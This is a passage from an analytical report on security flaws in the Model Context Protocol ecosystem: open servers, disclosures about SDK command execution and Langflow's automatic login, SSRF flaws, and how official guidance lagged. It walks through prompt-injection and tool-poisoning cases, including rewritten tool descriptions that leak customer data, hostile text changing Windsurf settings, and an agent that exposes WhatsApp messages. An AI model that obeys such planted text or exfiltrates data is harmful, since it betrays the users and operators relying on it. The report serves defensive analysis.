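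Under a policy in Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the maintainers must now wait at least twelve months after deprecating a feature before they remove it. This gives builders time to plan their upgrades, which may make them more willing to adopt new versions. But it also keeps features that have become security problems in the specification for longer. Automatic registration will remain until at least late July 2027. The network transport that the maintainers deprecated in March 2025 was still there in July 2026, when they gave it another year.

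Zhou and colleagues blame the mismatch between the specification and its deployments, both of which were moving quickly. In about a year, MCP went from no authentication requirements to a detailed OAuth framework, and many builders seem to have implemented only enough of it to make a connection work. Padilla also found abandoned projects whose servers were still online.

Age probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third scan, 193 (41.6%) had disappeared three days later. Some may have been offline only briefly, but such turnover suggests many scanned servers are recent. Neither study breaks its results down by protocol version, so we don't know how many open servers are outdated. A server built on the newest SDK can also be open, because the newest version still allows it.

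Servers that Padilla had rated as critical risks disappeared less often than the others. Of the 464 servers, 41 had that rating, and only nine of them (22%) were gone by the next scan, compared with 184 of the other 423 (about 43%). Padilla suggests that some of the riskiest servers stay online because they support real work. This is weak evidence, drawn from only 41 such servers and a single three-day interval, but it suggests that nobody should assume dangerous servers are mostly short-lived experiments that will disappear by themselves.

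### How a server can change after approval

A server with a secure login can still become unsafe after a user has approved it. When an application connects, it requests a list of the server's tools, which gives each tool's name, description and input format. The user may approve a tool based on this list, but the server's operator can change the tool later.

Suppose the lamp shop's staff have chosen "always allow" for a tool that searches the support mailbox. The tool's author could later rewrite its description so that the model includes customers' addresses in every search, or change the code to keep a copy of each message without touching the description. Either way, the old approval might still apply. Security researchers call a harmful change of this kind a "rug pull". Developers also routinely fix tools and add new ones, and these harmless changes look much the same at first.

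In the July 2026 version, clients can subscribe to notices that a tool list has changed, and each list comes with a suggested lifetime after which the client can fetch a fresh copy. These features help an honest server keep its clients up to date, but a client has to opt in to the notices, and a dishonest server can withhold them. The published list of changes includes no requirement that an application ask the user again when a tool's description changes.

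An application can instead save the list the user approved and compare later versions with it. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, which sits between agents and servers, includes such a comparison and grades the differences by severity. The comparison can reveal a changed input format, for instance, but not new code behind an unchanged entry, because a remote server's code never reaches the client. With a local server, the user can keep the package at one version, which prevents silent changes but means missing security fixes until somebody updates it.

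We have little evidence of how often rug pulls happen. Padilla's software recorded each server's tool list, waited 30 seconds or called a tool, and then requested the list again. It flagged 47 of the 414 servers for some form of tool poisoning, but this category also includes malicious text in the original list, and Padilla doesn't report how many lists changed. A test this short would also miss an operator who waited a week before changing the list.

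### Should the first version have required a login?

MCP's maintainers could argue that a flexible first version won adoption, and that they then tightened it with help from its users. They wrote in the July 2026 announcement that authorization takes up most of implementers' integration time. Requiring it at launch would have imposed that work on every weekend experiment, and it would have served little purpose on local servers. The maintainers might also have required the wrong thing. They revised the roles in their first OAuth design within three months, and their first choice for registration turned out badly. If both had been mandatory from the start, even more builders might have copied them.

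This is a good argument for exempting local servers and for not fixing every detail of OAuth at once, but it is weaker for servers on the internet. The maintainers could have required remote servers to authenticate callers, by any method, unless the operator had deliberately made the server public. That requirement probably wouldn't have reduced adoption much. Nobody can test this directly, because no otherwise identical protocol launched with stricter rules. Anthropic, and later OpenAI and Google, also backed MCP, which may have mattered more to its success than the lack of required authentication.

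The defence also can't explain why authorization is still optional. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot supported MCP, so the maintainers no longer needed to keep authorization optional to attract users. They still did so in the July 2026 version.

That version removes some old risks. Akamai, which sells security services, credits it with eliminating protocol-level session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers. Akamai also says it eliminates weak authentication, but that goes too far because servers can still operate without a login. The company warns that the new design leaves more security boundaries to developers. For example, the protocol no longer tracks sessions, so a server that stores a customer's shopping basket gives the model an identifier to send back later. The developer has to make sure that one customer can't use another's identifier. SecurityWeek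 notes that this kind of risk lies in the servers people build rather than in the protocol, so much will depend on whether the SDKs and their examples include such checks from the start.

Padilla compares MCP to the databases Elasticsearch and Redis, which accepted unauthenticated network connections by default in their early years and later needed large-scale fixes. Padilla proposes that MCP's SDKs turn on OAuth by default for networked servers and that the specification require an explicit setting to turn authentication off. Public documentation servers and demonstrations could still run without a login, but the lamp shop's programmer would have to choose to leave the refund tool open.

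## Vulnerability disclosures and who is held responsible

Suppose a stranger finds the lamp shop's refund tool on an open server and uses it to take money. The programmer could have added a login, the SDK's publisher could have turned one on by default, and MCP's maintainers could have required one. When researchers publish a flaw in an agent tool, the people involved may agree on what the software does but disagree about who should have prevented the harm.

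### Coding errors, unsafe defaults and intended behavior

A coding error makes software do something its maker didn't intend. If the refund server required a login but accepted expired tokens, its author would fix the check, and everyone who installed the update would be safer.

Software with an unsafe default is behaving as designed. For example, a server might have a good login feature that stays off until somebody turns it on. The maker can turn it on by default in the next release, but older installations may keep the old setting, and programs that relied on open access will stop working.

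Sometimes the maker replies that the software works as intended and that users are responsible for using it safely. For example, a payment company's SDK might refund any valid order that the calling program names. The company would reasonably expect a lamp shop using the SDK to check whether the customer is entitled to the refund.

These labels can change. A maker may spend years defending a convenient default as intended behavior, then start treating it as a vulnerability. One report can also cover more than one kind of flaw.

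### How a flaw becomes public

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the maker time to fix it before attackers learn about it. Researchers usually set a deadline, often 90 days, because a maker could otherwise leave users exposed indefinitely by not answering.

A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities, and its number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9103* (2026) is the Spanish cybersecurity institute's copy of an entry on Langflow, a tool for building agents. It lists the affected versions, describes the flaw, assigns it to a standard category and gives it a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The score reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much damage could follow, but not how many people were harmed.

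A vulnerability's category doesn't always reveal the kind of flaw. This one came from a setting that was on by default, but the entry lists it under missing authentication. The standard list also has a category for insecure defaults, and anyone counting unsafe defaults by that category would miss this entry.

Toolmakers influence which flaws enter the CVE catalogue of publicly known vulnerabilities. GitHub assigns the CVE numbers for the official Model Context Protocol (MCP) SDKs, and the MCP project keeps a list of intentional behaviors that it doesn't accept as vulnerabilities. A behavior on that list is unlikely to get its own CVE, although a product that uses it carelessly can get one.

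### OX Security's report on MCP's SDKs

To start a local MCP server, an application's developer supplies a program's name and arguments, and the SDK passes this command to the operating system. The SDK then checks whether the program responds as an MCP server. If it doesn't, the SDK returns an error, but the program has already run.

This causes no trouble when the developer wrote the command. But suppose the lamp shop had a web page where staff could add tools to the agent by entering any command. Anyone who could open the page could then run programs on the shop's machine.

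On 15 April 2026, the software-security vendor OX Security argued in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that the fault lay in MCP itself. It described the behavior as a design decision in the official SDKs for every supported programming language. According to MCPProxy (2026), a vendor's blog, OX had been sending reports to affected projects since November 2025. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, OX contacted Anthropic on 7 January and published 14 weeks later, after Anthropic had declined to change the design. OX told Anthropic beforehand that it would publish, and says Anthropic didn't object.

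In its summary, OX listed ten affected products with CVEs. They included the code editor Windsurf, the research agent GPT Researcher and LiteLLM, which companies use to send requests to different models. OX marked three as patched and one as carrying a warning. The other six had only been reported. None of the ten CVEs was for the MCP SDKs.

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* groups the failures by how an outsider could influence the command. Several products accepted a command on a settings page, in some cases without a login. Others had removed that option from the page, but their servers still accepted commands. In Windsurf, hostile text that the agent read could change the MCP settings without further action by the user.

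Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI require at least one approval before such a change, so their makers didn't accept the issue as a vulnerability. OX objects that users may approve without knowing what the change will do. The objection is fair, given how many unrequested actions got past the participants in Yan's experiment. Those were everyday actions, and a line in a settings file is probably harder to judge.

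### OX's estimates of the scale

OX estimates that the flaw affects software with more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. flyingpenguin gives download figures of 73 million for MCP's Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, another package for building MCP software. These add up to 152 million, so OX's download figure probably comes from them. But LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the Python SDK, so a single installation can count twice.

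Not every program containing the SDK has the flaw. Cantina, a security company, explains that an attack requires both a way for untrusted input to reach the launch command and a client that runs the command with rights useful to an attacker. An application that always starts the same trusted server contains the SDK, but untrusted input cannot reach its launch command.

The estimate of 200,000 is less well supported. According to flyingpenguin, OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and estimated the remaining 190,000-plus. OX wrote "up to 200,000", but flyingpenguin changed this to "more than 200,000", and the headline of VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* gave the number without a qualifier.

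The CVEs and OX's tests are better evidence. OX ran commands on six live platforms with real users, so the problem wasn't confined to abandoned demonstrations. It also submitted a malicious test server to 11 MCP directories, and nine accepted it.

### Anthropic's reply and the change to the security notes

Anthropic told OX that the behavior was "expected". VentureBeat found nothing else from Anthropic on the record. The company issued no statement and didn't answer VentureBeat's request for comment. flyingpenguin quotes a longer reply to OX: "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". The quote is plausible, but flyingpenguin is a critic who promotes a rival tool, so it is weaker evidence of Anthropic's position than a published statement would be.

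After OX's first report, Anthropic added a recommendation to MCP's security notes that stdio adapters "should be used with caution", but it did not change how the SDKs start programs.

MCP's security page, in a copy from July 2026, explains the reasoning more fully. It says that a malicious local server can run any code "by virtue of being run" and that "the SDK's stdio transport is not a sandbox". The page describes a malicious server attacking a legitimate client, or the reverse. Most of OX's cases were different, because a legitimate application took its launch command from an outsider.

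The maintainers already knew about a closely related problem. In July 2025, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) warned that applications offering one-click installation could run hidden commands on users' machines. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires these applications to show the whole command, warn the user and get approval. It recommends a sandbox but doesn't require one, and says stdio "is not inherently vulnerable". Cantina also quotes the maintainers' meeting notes of 31 March 2026, two weeks before OX published, which equate stdio with "arbitrary local binary execution".

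The two sides largely agree about what the SDKs do. But the July 2025 requirements cover one-click installation, and a developer building a settings page for a web application could easily conclude that the requirements didn't apply.

### Who should have prevented the harm?

OX's case for holding the SDKs' publisher responsible can be set out in four premises:

1. The SDKs run any command an application passes to them, without a check or a warning in the code.
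2. It was foreseeable that some developers would let outsiders influence that command.
3. The publisher could prevent much of the resulting harm with one change, while developers would have to solve the problem separately in hundreds of products.
4. Whoever can prevent a foreseeable harm much more cheaply than anyone else ought to do so.

Therefore the publisher should have changed the SDKs, and it bears some of the responsibility for what happened because it didn't.

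The first premise is undisputed. Delimarsky's proposal supports the second, because it warned that developers might unknowingly build vulnerable installation features if there were no explicit requirements. The fourth is a moral claim, close to the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's idea of the "cheapest cost avoider", and it can apply even where no law obliges a maker to handle vulnerabilities. It also doesn't excuse anyone else. A developer who lets strangers enter commands on a public web page has made a serious mistake, whatever the SDK does.

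Anthropic's best reply is that starting a local program is no more dangerous than installing a package from a public registry, which also runs a stranger's code with the developer's own permissions. Common programming languages have a function that starts any program, and when a website passes a visitor's text to that function, the website gets the CVE, not the language. An SDK also can't check whether a program is a genuine MCP server without starting it, and a malicious program could return all the expected responses.

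The comparison works well for someone who chooses a server and installs it on their own laptop, but less well for OX's web applications, where one person chose the program and another person's machine ran it. Developers' expectations also differ, because a function for starting programs has an obvious purpose, while someone adding an MCP connector may think they are filling in connection details.

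Other toolmakers answered much as Anthropic did. LangChain told OX that the application's author has to check untrusted input, and FastMCP replied that starting a program was part of the specification. Other toolmakers on OX's list of rejected reports argued that their products were meant to let users run code, or that a sandbox contained the code. OX concedes that a sandbox can protect other users' data but points out that an attacker could still use the machine's computing power.

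flyingpenguin takes the similarity of these answers as a sign of shallow thinking. They could equally be several competent teams reaching the same correct conclusion. Either way, they are unusually direct evidence that a default has become a norm among toolmakers. They don't tell us whether the developers who build on these tools accept it too.

OX proposed that the SDKs start only programs described in a manifest (a file prepared in advance), block risky programs by default, or require developers to set a flag before accepting a changeable command. It also proposed that directories require signed information from verified developers. To establish the third premise, OX would need to show that these changes would have prevented most of its ten CVEs without breaking many legitimate products.

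Flowise, a tool for building agents and one of OX's examples, already allowed only certain commands and removed special characters, yet OX bypassed these checks in a single step. OX concludes that developers can't be expected to solve the problem themselves. But a list of permitted programs in the SDK could fail in the same way, because many local servers start through the same general-purpose programs that Flowise permitted. A manifest would protect better, provided outsiders couldn't edit it.

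The flag takes less effort and is easier to test. Researchers could ask one group of developers to build a settings page with the current SDK and another to build it with a version that requires a setting labeled "unsafe", then compare how many pages in each group accept a stranger's command. Acar and colleagues used a similar method to compare sources of programming advice. If most developers set the flag just to make their code work, Anthropic's position would look stronger.

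Anthropic would have to show that developers could reasonably have known what they had to check, and that the proposed changes would cause more problems than they prevented. The first claim is hard to defend because OX found so many separate teams making the same mistake, and other researchers had already reported similar flaws in at least five products during 2025 and 2026. A count of applications that need changeable commands would help support the second.

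It is also unclear who "the maker" was when OX contacted Anthropic, which had donated MCP a month earlier, in December 2025. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026) lists maintainers from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Any of them could have proposed a flag, so it seems unfair to blame Anthropic alone for the lack of one.

In its May 2026 guidance on MCP, the NSA said developers could not deal with such risks as isolated problems at individual endpoints. It wanted changes throughout, starting with the design of the protocol. This supports OX's general approach, but the NSA was discussing MCP's risks as a whole, so its guidance doesn't establish whether this particular behavior is a vulnerability.

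### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow's maker did accept that its default was a vulnerability. Langflow, which IBM owns, lets people build agents without writing much code. By default, it logged every visitor in as an administrator. Its designers intended this for local use, and it is convenient on a laptop that nobody else can reach. But OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports more than 915 copies of Langflow on the public internet.

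OX told Langflow on 11 January 2026 that outsiders could get a login token without a password and then use the MCP settings to run commands. OX received a direct acknowledgment on 18 March. IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced a fix for the automatic login on 2 July, nearly six months after OX's report, and credited a different research team. Until then, any caller on the network could get an administrator's token that lasted 365 days. IBM told users to upgrade to version 1.10.1.

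That upgrade left other vulnerabilities. On 14 July, IBM announced that versions up to and including 1.10.1 contained hard-coded credentials, and it fixed them in 1.10.2. *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* describes how such credentials could leave an operator exposed even after turning off automatic login, the unsafe default. While automatic login was on, Langflow created an administrator account with a publicly known password. It was supposed to remove the account when the operator turned automatic login off, but failed to do so if anyone had already used it.

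Langflow's MCP support had another gap. It had its own authentication setting, which defaulted to "none", and IBM said in August that a check meant to require a key did not cover this value. When a component called MCP Composer was on, Langflow still treated callers without credentials as administrators. IBM described the gap as "an incomplete fix of a prior remediation".

Unsafe defaults can also make coding errors worse. In another bulletin, IBM described a feature that was supposed to check submitted code but ran parts of it. The feature required a token, but automatic login supplied one, so outsiders could run code on installations with default settings.

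IBM published a further bulletin on 28 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, reports that the bulletin covered four flaws in every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8. Two of them scored 9.8 and could be exploited without an account. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026), attackers could use them to bypass authentication and run code remotely. These may have been ordinary coding errors unrelated to the old default. Still, an operator who had installed every earlier fix remained exposed until version 1.13.0.

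In August, the Cybersecurity Advisors Network's *Week 34* (2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting a chain of Langflow flaws that begins with automatic login. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported attacks through a different flaw on 1 September, and eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported exploitation attempts in October. Because these reports concern more than one flaw, we can't attribute all of the attacks to the automatic login default.

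Langflow's case also supports Anthropic's argument in one respect. Automatic login let a stranger in even if the operator had only put the program on a network. With MCP's SDKs, a developer first has to build something that passes along an outsider's command. It is reasonable to hold a maker more responsible for a default that is dangerous by itself than for a function that becomes dangerous when another developer misuses it. But Langflow's users could combine the two problems without writing any code, because its developers had already connected the SDK to a settings page.

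### The same flaw in five organizations' servers

If common patterns spread errors, teams that share no code should make the same mistakes. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, predicted this for server-side request forgery in May 2026. This class of flaw occurs in an MCP server when a tool accepts a web address from an agent and contacts it without checking where it leads. Someone who can influence the agent may then be able to reach internal systems closed to outsiders.

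By October, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang had each fixed a flaw of this kind in their MCP servers. Stanciuc reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026) that Mohiuddin found all five flaws. Google's public advisory confirms its flaw, credits Mohiuddin and rates the severity 8.0. Stanciuc relies on Mohiuddin's account for JPMorgan's and Weaviate's fixes. He also says five servers run by US federal agencies have unresolved findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

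JPMorgan's server is the most interesting of the five because its developers started from a safer design, an Amazon Web Services project that never contacted addresses supplied by the caller. JPMorgan's version had two tools that fetched content, but only one checked addresses against an approved list. Somebody therefore introduced the error while adding a feature to the original code.

This fits Mohiuddin's prediction but only partly supports the idea that builders inherit unsafe settings. The five teams had a similar task, since an agent that searches documents or databases often needs a server to fetch something for it. Developers can make the same mistake independently when a task makes it easy, and request forgery was a common flaw in web software long before MCP.

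Mohiuddin was also looking for this flaw, and we can't tell from five successful reports how often he looked and found nothing. A better test would be to compare randomly chosen MCP servers with ordinary web services that also fetch addresses for their users. If the MCP servers had the flaw much more often, MCP's examples or its way of describing tools would be a likely cause.

Mohiuddin's Internet Engineering Task Force draft cites other people's public reports of the flaw in two servers, one in MCP's own collection and one in Microsoft's browser-automation project. These reports somewhat reduce the concern that one researcher saw the same pattern everywhere. A flaw in MCP's own collection could spread further than most, because developers may treat those servers as models to copy.

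MCP's official guidance may also have left a gap here. Its section on request forgery explains how clients and login services should check addresses, but doesn't cover the tools a server offers. A JPMorgan developer who consulted it for help with a document-fetching tool would have found useful general precautions, but nothing specific to such tools.

The maintainers do accept that errors can spread through shared designs. The MCP security page attributes many vulnerabilities to patterns that several SDKs implement in the same way. When one SDK has a flaw, its maintainers check whether the others are affected so they can release fixes together. This process works for the official SDKs, but the five organizations had to fix their servers separately because the faulty code was their own.

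### Counting vulnerabilities across skills and servers

Researchers choose what to examine, so individual disclosures can't show how common flaws are. Broader counts try to measure this by applying the same checks to many packages. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues analyzed 31,132 skills, which are add-on packages for agents, from two online marketplaces. They found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them.

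Their software searched each skill for suspicious patterns and then used a language model to judge what the skill did. It looked for 14 patterns, including prompt injection, data theft and excessive privileges. About 5% of the skills had severe patterns that suggested their authors meant harm. Skills that included executable scripts had roughly twice the odds of a vulnerability as skills that contained only instructions.

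When Liu and colleagues checked the software's results, 86.7% of the skills it flagged were vulnerable, and it had found 82.5% of the vulnerable ones. If those rates held for all 31,132 skills, about 1,080 of the 8,126 flagged skills would be false alarms, and the software would have missed about 1,500 vulnerable ones. About 27% of all the skills would then be vulnerable. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the headline figure is a reasonable estimate for what the researchers counted.

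The 26.1% figure uses a broader definition of "vulnerable" than most readers would assume, though. A skill that asks for more access than it needs can count as vulnerable even if its author is honest and nobody attacks it. An abandoned skill also counts as much as one that thousands of people use every day. Users would face much less risk than the figure suggests if the vulnerable skills were mostly unused, and more if they included the most popular ones.

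An October 2026 report counted 253 vulnerabilities in 118 MCP servers, or slightly more than two per server. This average doesn't show how common vulnerabilities are in MCP servers generally, because that depends on how many servers the researchers examined. Finding flaws in 118 servers would be alarming if they examined only those 118, but if they examined 5,000, the share with flaws would be 2.4%. The count also depends on the method, because an automated scanner may report the same mistake once for every tool on a server, while a person reviewing the code might call it one flaw.

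Neither count can show that inherited defaults caused the problems. To show that, researchers would have to record whether each flaw came from an SDK's setting, an example the developer had copied, or the developer's own code. JPMorgan's server would belong in the last group, but a simple count would add it to the MCP total.

CVE counts also depend on how closely researchers examine a product. A popular product with an active security team may have more CVEs than an obscure one that nobody has examined. Langflow's long list partly reflects the attention it received after the first reports. A rise in CVEs could mean that software is getting worse, or that researchers with better tools are finding flaws that were always there.

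The largest gap in the evidence is how much harm these vulnerabilities have caused. Langflow is the only case here with published reports of real attacks, and those reports don't include how many organizations lost data or money. Victims may never notice a theft, and companies that do notice often have no reason to disclose it. Insurance claims and logs from affected services would be better sources than another scan. They could also show whether operators who had losses had kept the default settings.

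## How fast tools and public rules have moved

The NSA published its guidance on MCP on 20 May 2026, five weeks after OX Security's report and almost 18 months after Anthropic launched the protocol. But the guidance isn't regulation, and some of the laws that bind the lamp shop are years older than MCP, so this gap doesn't show that developer tools spread security assumptions faster than regulation does.

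### What counts as faster

Tools and public rules reach builders in stages:

- A tool's first release is the day builders can download it.
- A tool is in wide use when most builders or products in a stated group have adopted it. For MCP, the end of 2025 is a reasonable date, because most of the prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues studied supported it by then.
- Official guidance is advice from a public body. A builder can ignore it without breaking the law.
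- A binding duty begins on the date from which ignoring a requirement breaks the law.
- Enforcement happens when a regulator or court applies a duty to a particular company.

It is fairer to compare the date a tool came into wide use with the date a binding duty covered the same setting than to compare the tool's first release with the law's first enforcement. By the second measure the tool will almost always have come first, but few people use a tool on the day it comes out, and nobody could expect officials to have advice ready by then. A law can also cover the refund agent without covering the setting, as the EU's data protection regulation does.

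### The dates since MCP's launch

| Date | Event | Months after launch | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| 25 November 2024 | Anthropic launches MCP | 0 | No |
| End of 2025 | MCP is in wide use | 13 | No |
| 8 January 2026 | NIST requests information on agent security | 13 | No |
| 5 February 2026 | NIST publishes its concept paper on agent identity | 14 | No |
| 17 February 2026 | NIST describes its AI Agent Standards Initiative | 15 | No |
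| 30 April 2026 | Six cyber agencies publish joint guidance on agents | 17 | No |
| 20 May 2026 | The NSA publishes guidance on MCP | 18 | No |
| 28 July 2026 | MCP's fifth version comes out | 20 | No |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | 22 | No |
| October 2026 | US agencies publish practices for agent incidents | 23 | No |

MCP was already widely used when NIST issued its request for information. None of these documents creates a binding duty, so the tools were well ahead of these official efforts on settings specific to agents, such as approval of tool calls.

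The delay looks shorter when measured from the end of 2025, less than five months before the NSA's guidance. Officials had also given general advice before MCP existed, including an April 2024 NSA paper on deploying AI systems securely, which the joint guidance of April 2026 cites. A builder who followed ordinary security advice would have known, without a document about MCP, that a refund tool on the internet should have a login.

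Guidance on a fast-changing tool also goes out of date quickly. MCP had gone through four versions by 20 May, including the launch version. The NSA based its guidance on the November 2025 version, and some of its warnings are about attackers hijacking a session between a client and a server. The fifth version, released ten weeks after 20 May, removed protocol-level sessions. Most of the NSA's advice still applies, though, because authorization is still optional.

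### NIST's questions and its plan for standards

NIST began with a *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), in which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave developers, deployers and security researchers until 9 March to answer questions on five topics. Some questions concerned controls that builders often inherit. CAISI asked how mature the available practices were, listing network permissions and approvals for consequential actions as examples. It also asked what documentation from upstream developers would help the companies that build on their products, but it did not ask about default settings.

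In its request, CAISI focused on risks that come from having a machine learning model inside the system, such as prompt injection. It set aside risks that agents share with other software, including flaws in authentication. An MCP server without a login seems to fall largely in the excluded category, because a stranger can call it without using a model. The request therefore gave little attention to one of the most common weaknesses in the tools.

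Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, report wide agreement among commenters that agents bring new security threats and that worries about security hold back adoption. Commenters' suggestions for government included offering implementation guidance, helping companies share information and promoting standards.

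NIST's February concept paper led to a similar project. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, NIST proposed to test identity and authorization methods in its laboratories, using commercially available technology, and to publish a practical guide. The guide could help companies configure the products they buy, but vendors would already have chosen the defaults.

NIST also chose to leave the standards to industry. Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency plans to produce "voluntary guidelines" to inform industry-led standards, help remove barriers to open protocols, and fund research on agent identity. Its stated goals include wide adoption of agents and US dominance in the technology. The lack of binding rules from NIST therefore reflects a policy choice as well as slow procedure. Even if NIST had started a year earlier, toolmakers would have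 been free to ignore its guidelines.

Other institutions can still pressure companies to follow voluntary guidelines. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what financial supervisors expect and what buyers require in contracts. Pillsbury sells help with responding to NIST, so it has a reason to stress the frameworks' importance, but its claim is plausible because a bank has to answer its supervisor's questions and can refuse to buy a product that doesn't meet its requirements. The lamp shop has no such supervisor and little bargaining power with the publisher of a software framework.

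### The joint guidance from six agencies

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is much more specific. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with two US agencies and the national cyber centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April, and CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May.

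The agencies recommend that organizations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad access. The agencies also want a person to approve any action that is high-impact or hard to reverse. The lamp shop's agent pays out money without approval and runs on a computer that holds the accounts, so it goes against most of this advice. One of the agencies' scenarios is fairly close to the shop's situation. A company connects a third-party scheduling component to an agent that handles support tickets, gives it broad access at the start and never checks again. An attacker takes over the component and eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

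In a section called "Secure by default", the agencies recommend that an agent stop by default and refer uncertain cases to a human reviewer. If the publishers of agent frameworks adopted this, a new refund agent would start with more protection than the AI SDK now gives it. But the agencies address that section mainly to vendors and operators, and tell developers that they "may want to reference" it. Elsewhere they advise developers and vendors to build in fail-safe defaults and to log an agent's actions by default. They don't specify which kinds of tool call an SDK should hold for approval.

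The amount of advice is also a problem for small firms. The agencies list more than 100 practices, from limiting an agent's permissions to having agents prove cryptographically that they are running unmodified code. A bank's security department could work through such a list, but the lamp shop's programmer, who built the agent in two days, would probably rely on whatever the framework already did.

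The agencies' guidance leaves room for disagreement about Anthropic's auto mode. The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. About three months after the guidance came out, Anthropic made a model the default reviewer of commands in Claude Code on several plans. A critic could say that a model now decides when a person gets to intervene. Anthropic could reply that it made the decision as the designer, and that the agencies themselves recommend having a second agent check new tasks against policy. Both readings are reasonable, and the guidance doesn't give anyone the authority to decide between them.

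The NSA says organizations "are encouraged" to adopt the guidance. The document's disclaimer describes it as general material, not legal advice.

### The NSA's guidance on MCP

The NSA calls MCP "the de facto standard" for communication among a growing range of AI services. The agency lists business, finance, law and software development among the industries that use MCP, and says the protocol has spread faster than its security model has developed. It compares MCP to early web protocols, whose flexible designs left implementers to work out how to use them safely.

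This is strong official support for part of the claim about speed, because an intelligence agency has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate MCP's reach or weaknesses. But the NSA compares MCP's adoption with MCP's security, not with regulation, and it gives no adoption figures. Its judgment that MCP is a de facto standard for connecting services doesn't show that builders accept every setting that comes with it.

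The NSA illustrates an inherited assumption with a small server that provides weather information. Its developer adds no restrictions because forecasts are public. Somebody later reuses the server to handle sensitive data about people or equipment at the same location. The server still has no restrictions, so it becomes dangerous without anyone making a new mistake.

The NSA also describes a demonstration in which researchers connected a malicious MCP server to an agent that already had a trusted server for WhatsApp. The malicious server offered a harmless tool at installation and changed its instructions after the second use. The agent then exposed the user's messages. The demonstration shows that a server can change after approval, as critics of MCP had feared, but not that criminals have done this.

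Most of the NSA's recommendations are for organizations that adopt MCP. The agency advises them to choose servers that are still maintained, restrict outgoing traffic with a proxy, run each tool in a sandbox, log every call and scan their own networks for unauthorized servers. Some of the advice is for developers who build clients and servers, but the NSA says adopters can carry out most of it with standard security software. The NSA's announcement also presents the guidance as help for organizations that use MCP in high-stakes or production environments (NSA, 2026).

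The NSA's recommendations don't fully address the cause it identifies. It traces the risks to the protocol's design and says that secure-by-default behavior will require clearer specifications as well as careful coding, but it names no SDK default that the publishers should change. Each adopter still has to add protections around the same permissive defaults. The NSA's mission may explain this. It is responsible for protecting national security systems, the Department of War and defense contractors, and it can advise them directly about the software they use, but it can only try to persuade MCP's maintainers.

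### Incident practices and the White House Accord

President Trump renamed AI "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports. By October, NIST's CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The NSA's AI security center also changed its name. Newer US documents refer to "SI agents", so a search for official advice on AI agents can miss them.

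*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices, which include restricting an agent's access, preparing to shut it down, notifying the government of incidents and sharing information publicly. The agencies wrote it mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents, but they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

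The agencies' definition of a control incident leaves out many failures that unsafe defaults make possible. It covers only significant actions that neither the operator nor an attacker instructed the agent to take. The agencies count a prompt injection as an instruction, so the GitHub demonstration, in which an agent obeyed a stranger's bug report, would not qualify. If the refund agent misread the returns policy and paid out thousands of dollars by itself, that might qualify, but the document still wouldn't require the shop to report it.

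The White House Accord, signed on 29 September, also focuses on the companies that develop the most advanced models. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They committed to independent audits, a board-level committee that reviews progress, and internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves".

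The Accord could affect developer tools indirectly. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia all publish agent tools as well as models, and the signatories promised controls to stop models from hacking into technical systems. An auditor checking that promise might examine the sandbox in a company's coding agent. But the reported commitments concern models and don't require a company to change an approval setting in an SDK. Amazon Web Services, Vercel, LangChain and IBM, which publish or own some of the frameworks builders use, did not sign.

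Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as "a start", according to Duball, so later commitments could still cover developer tools.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, is a broader diplomatic statement of intent about the risks of frontier models. It describes protecting citizens and businesses as a collective responsibility but is not a rule for toolmakers.

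### Laws that already apply to agents

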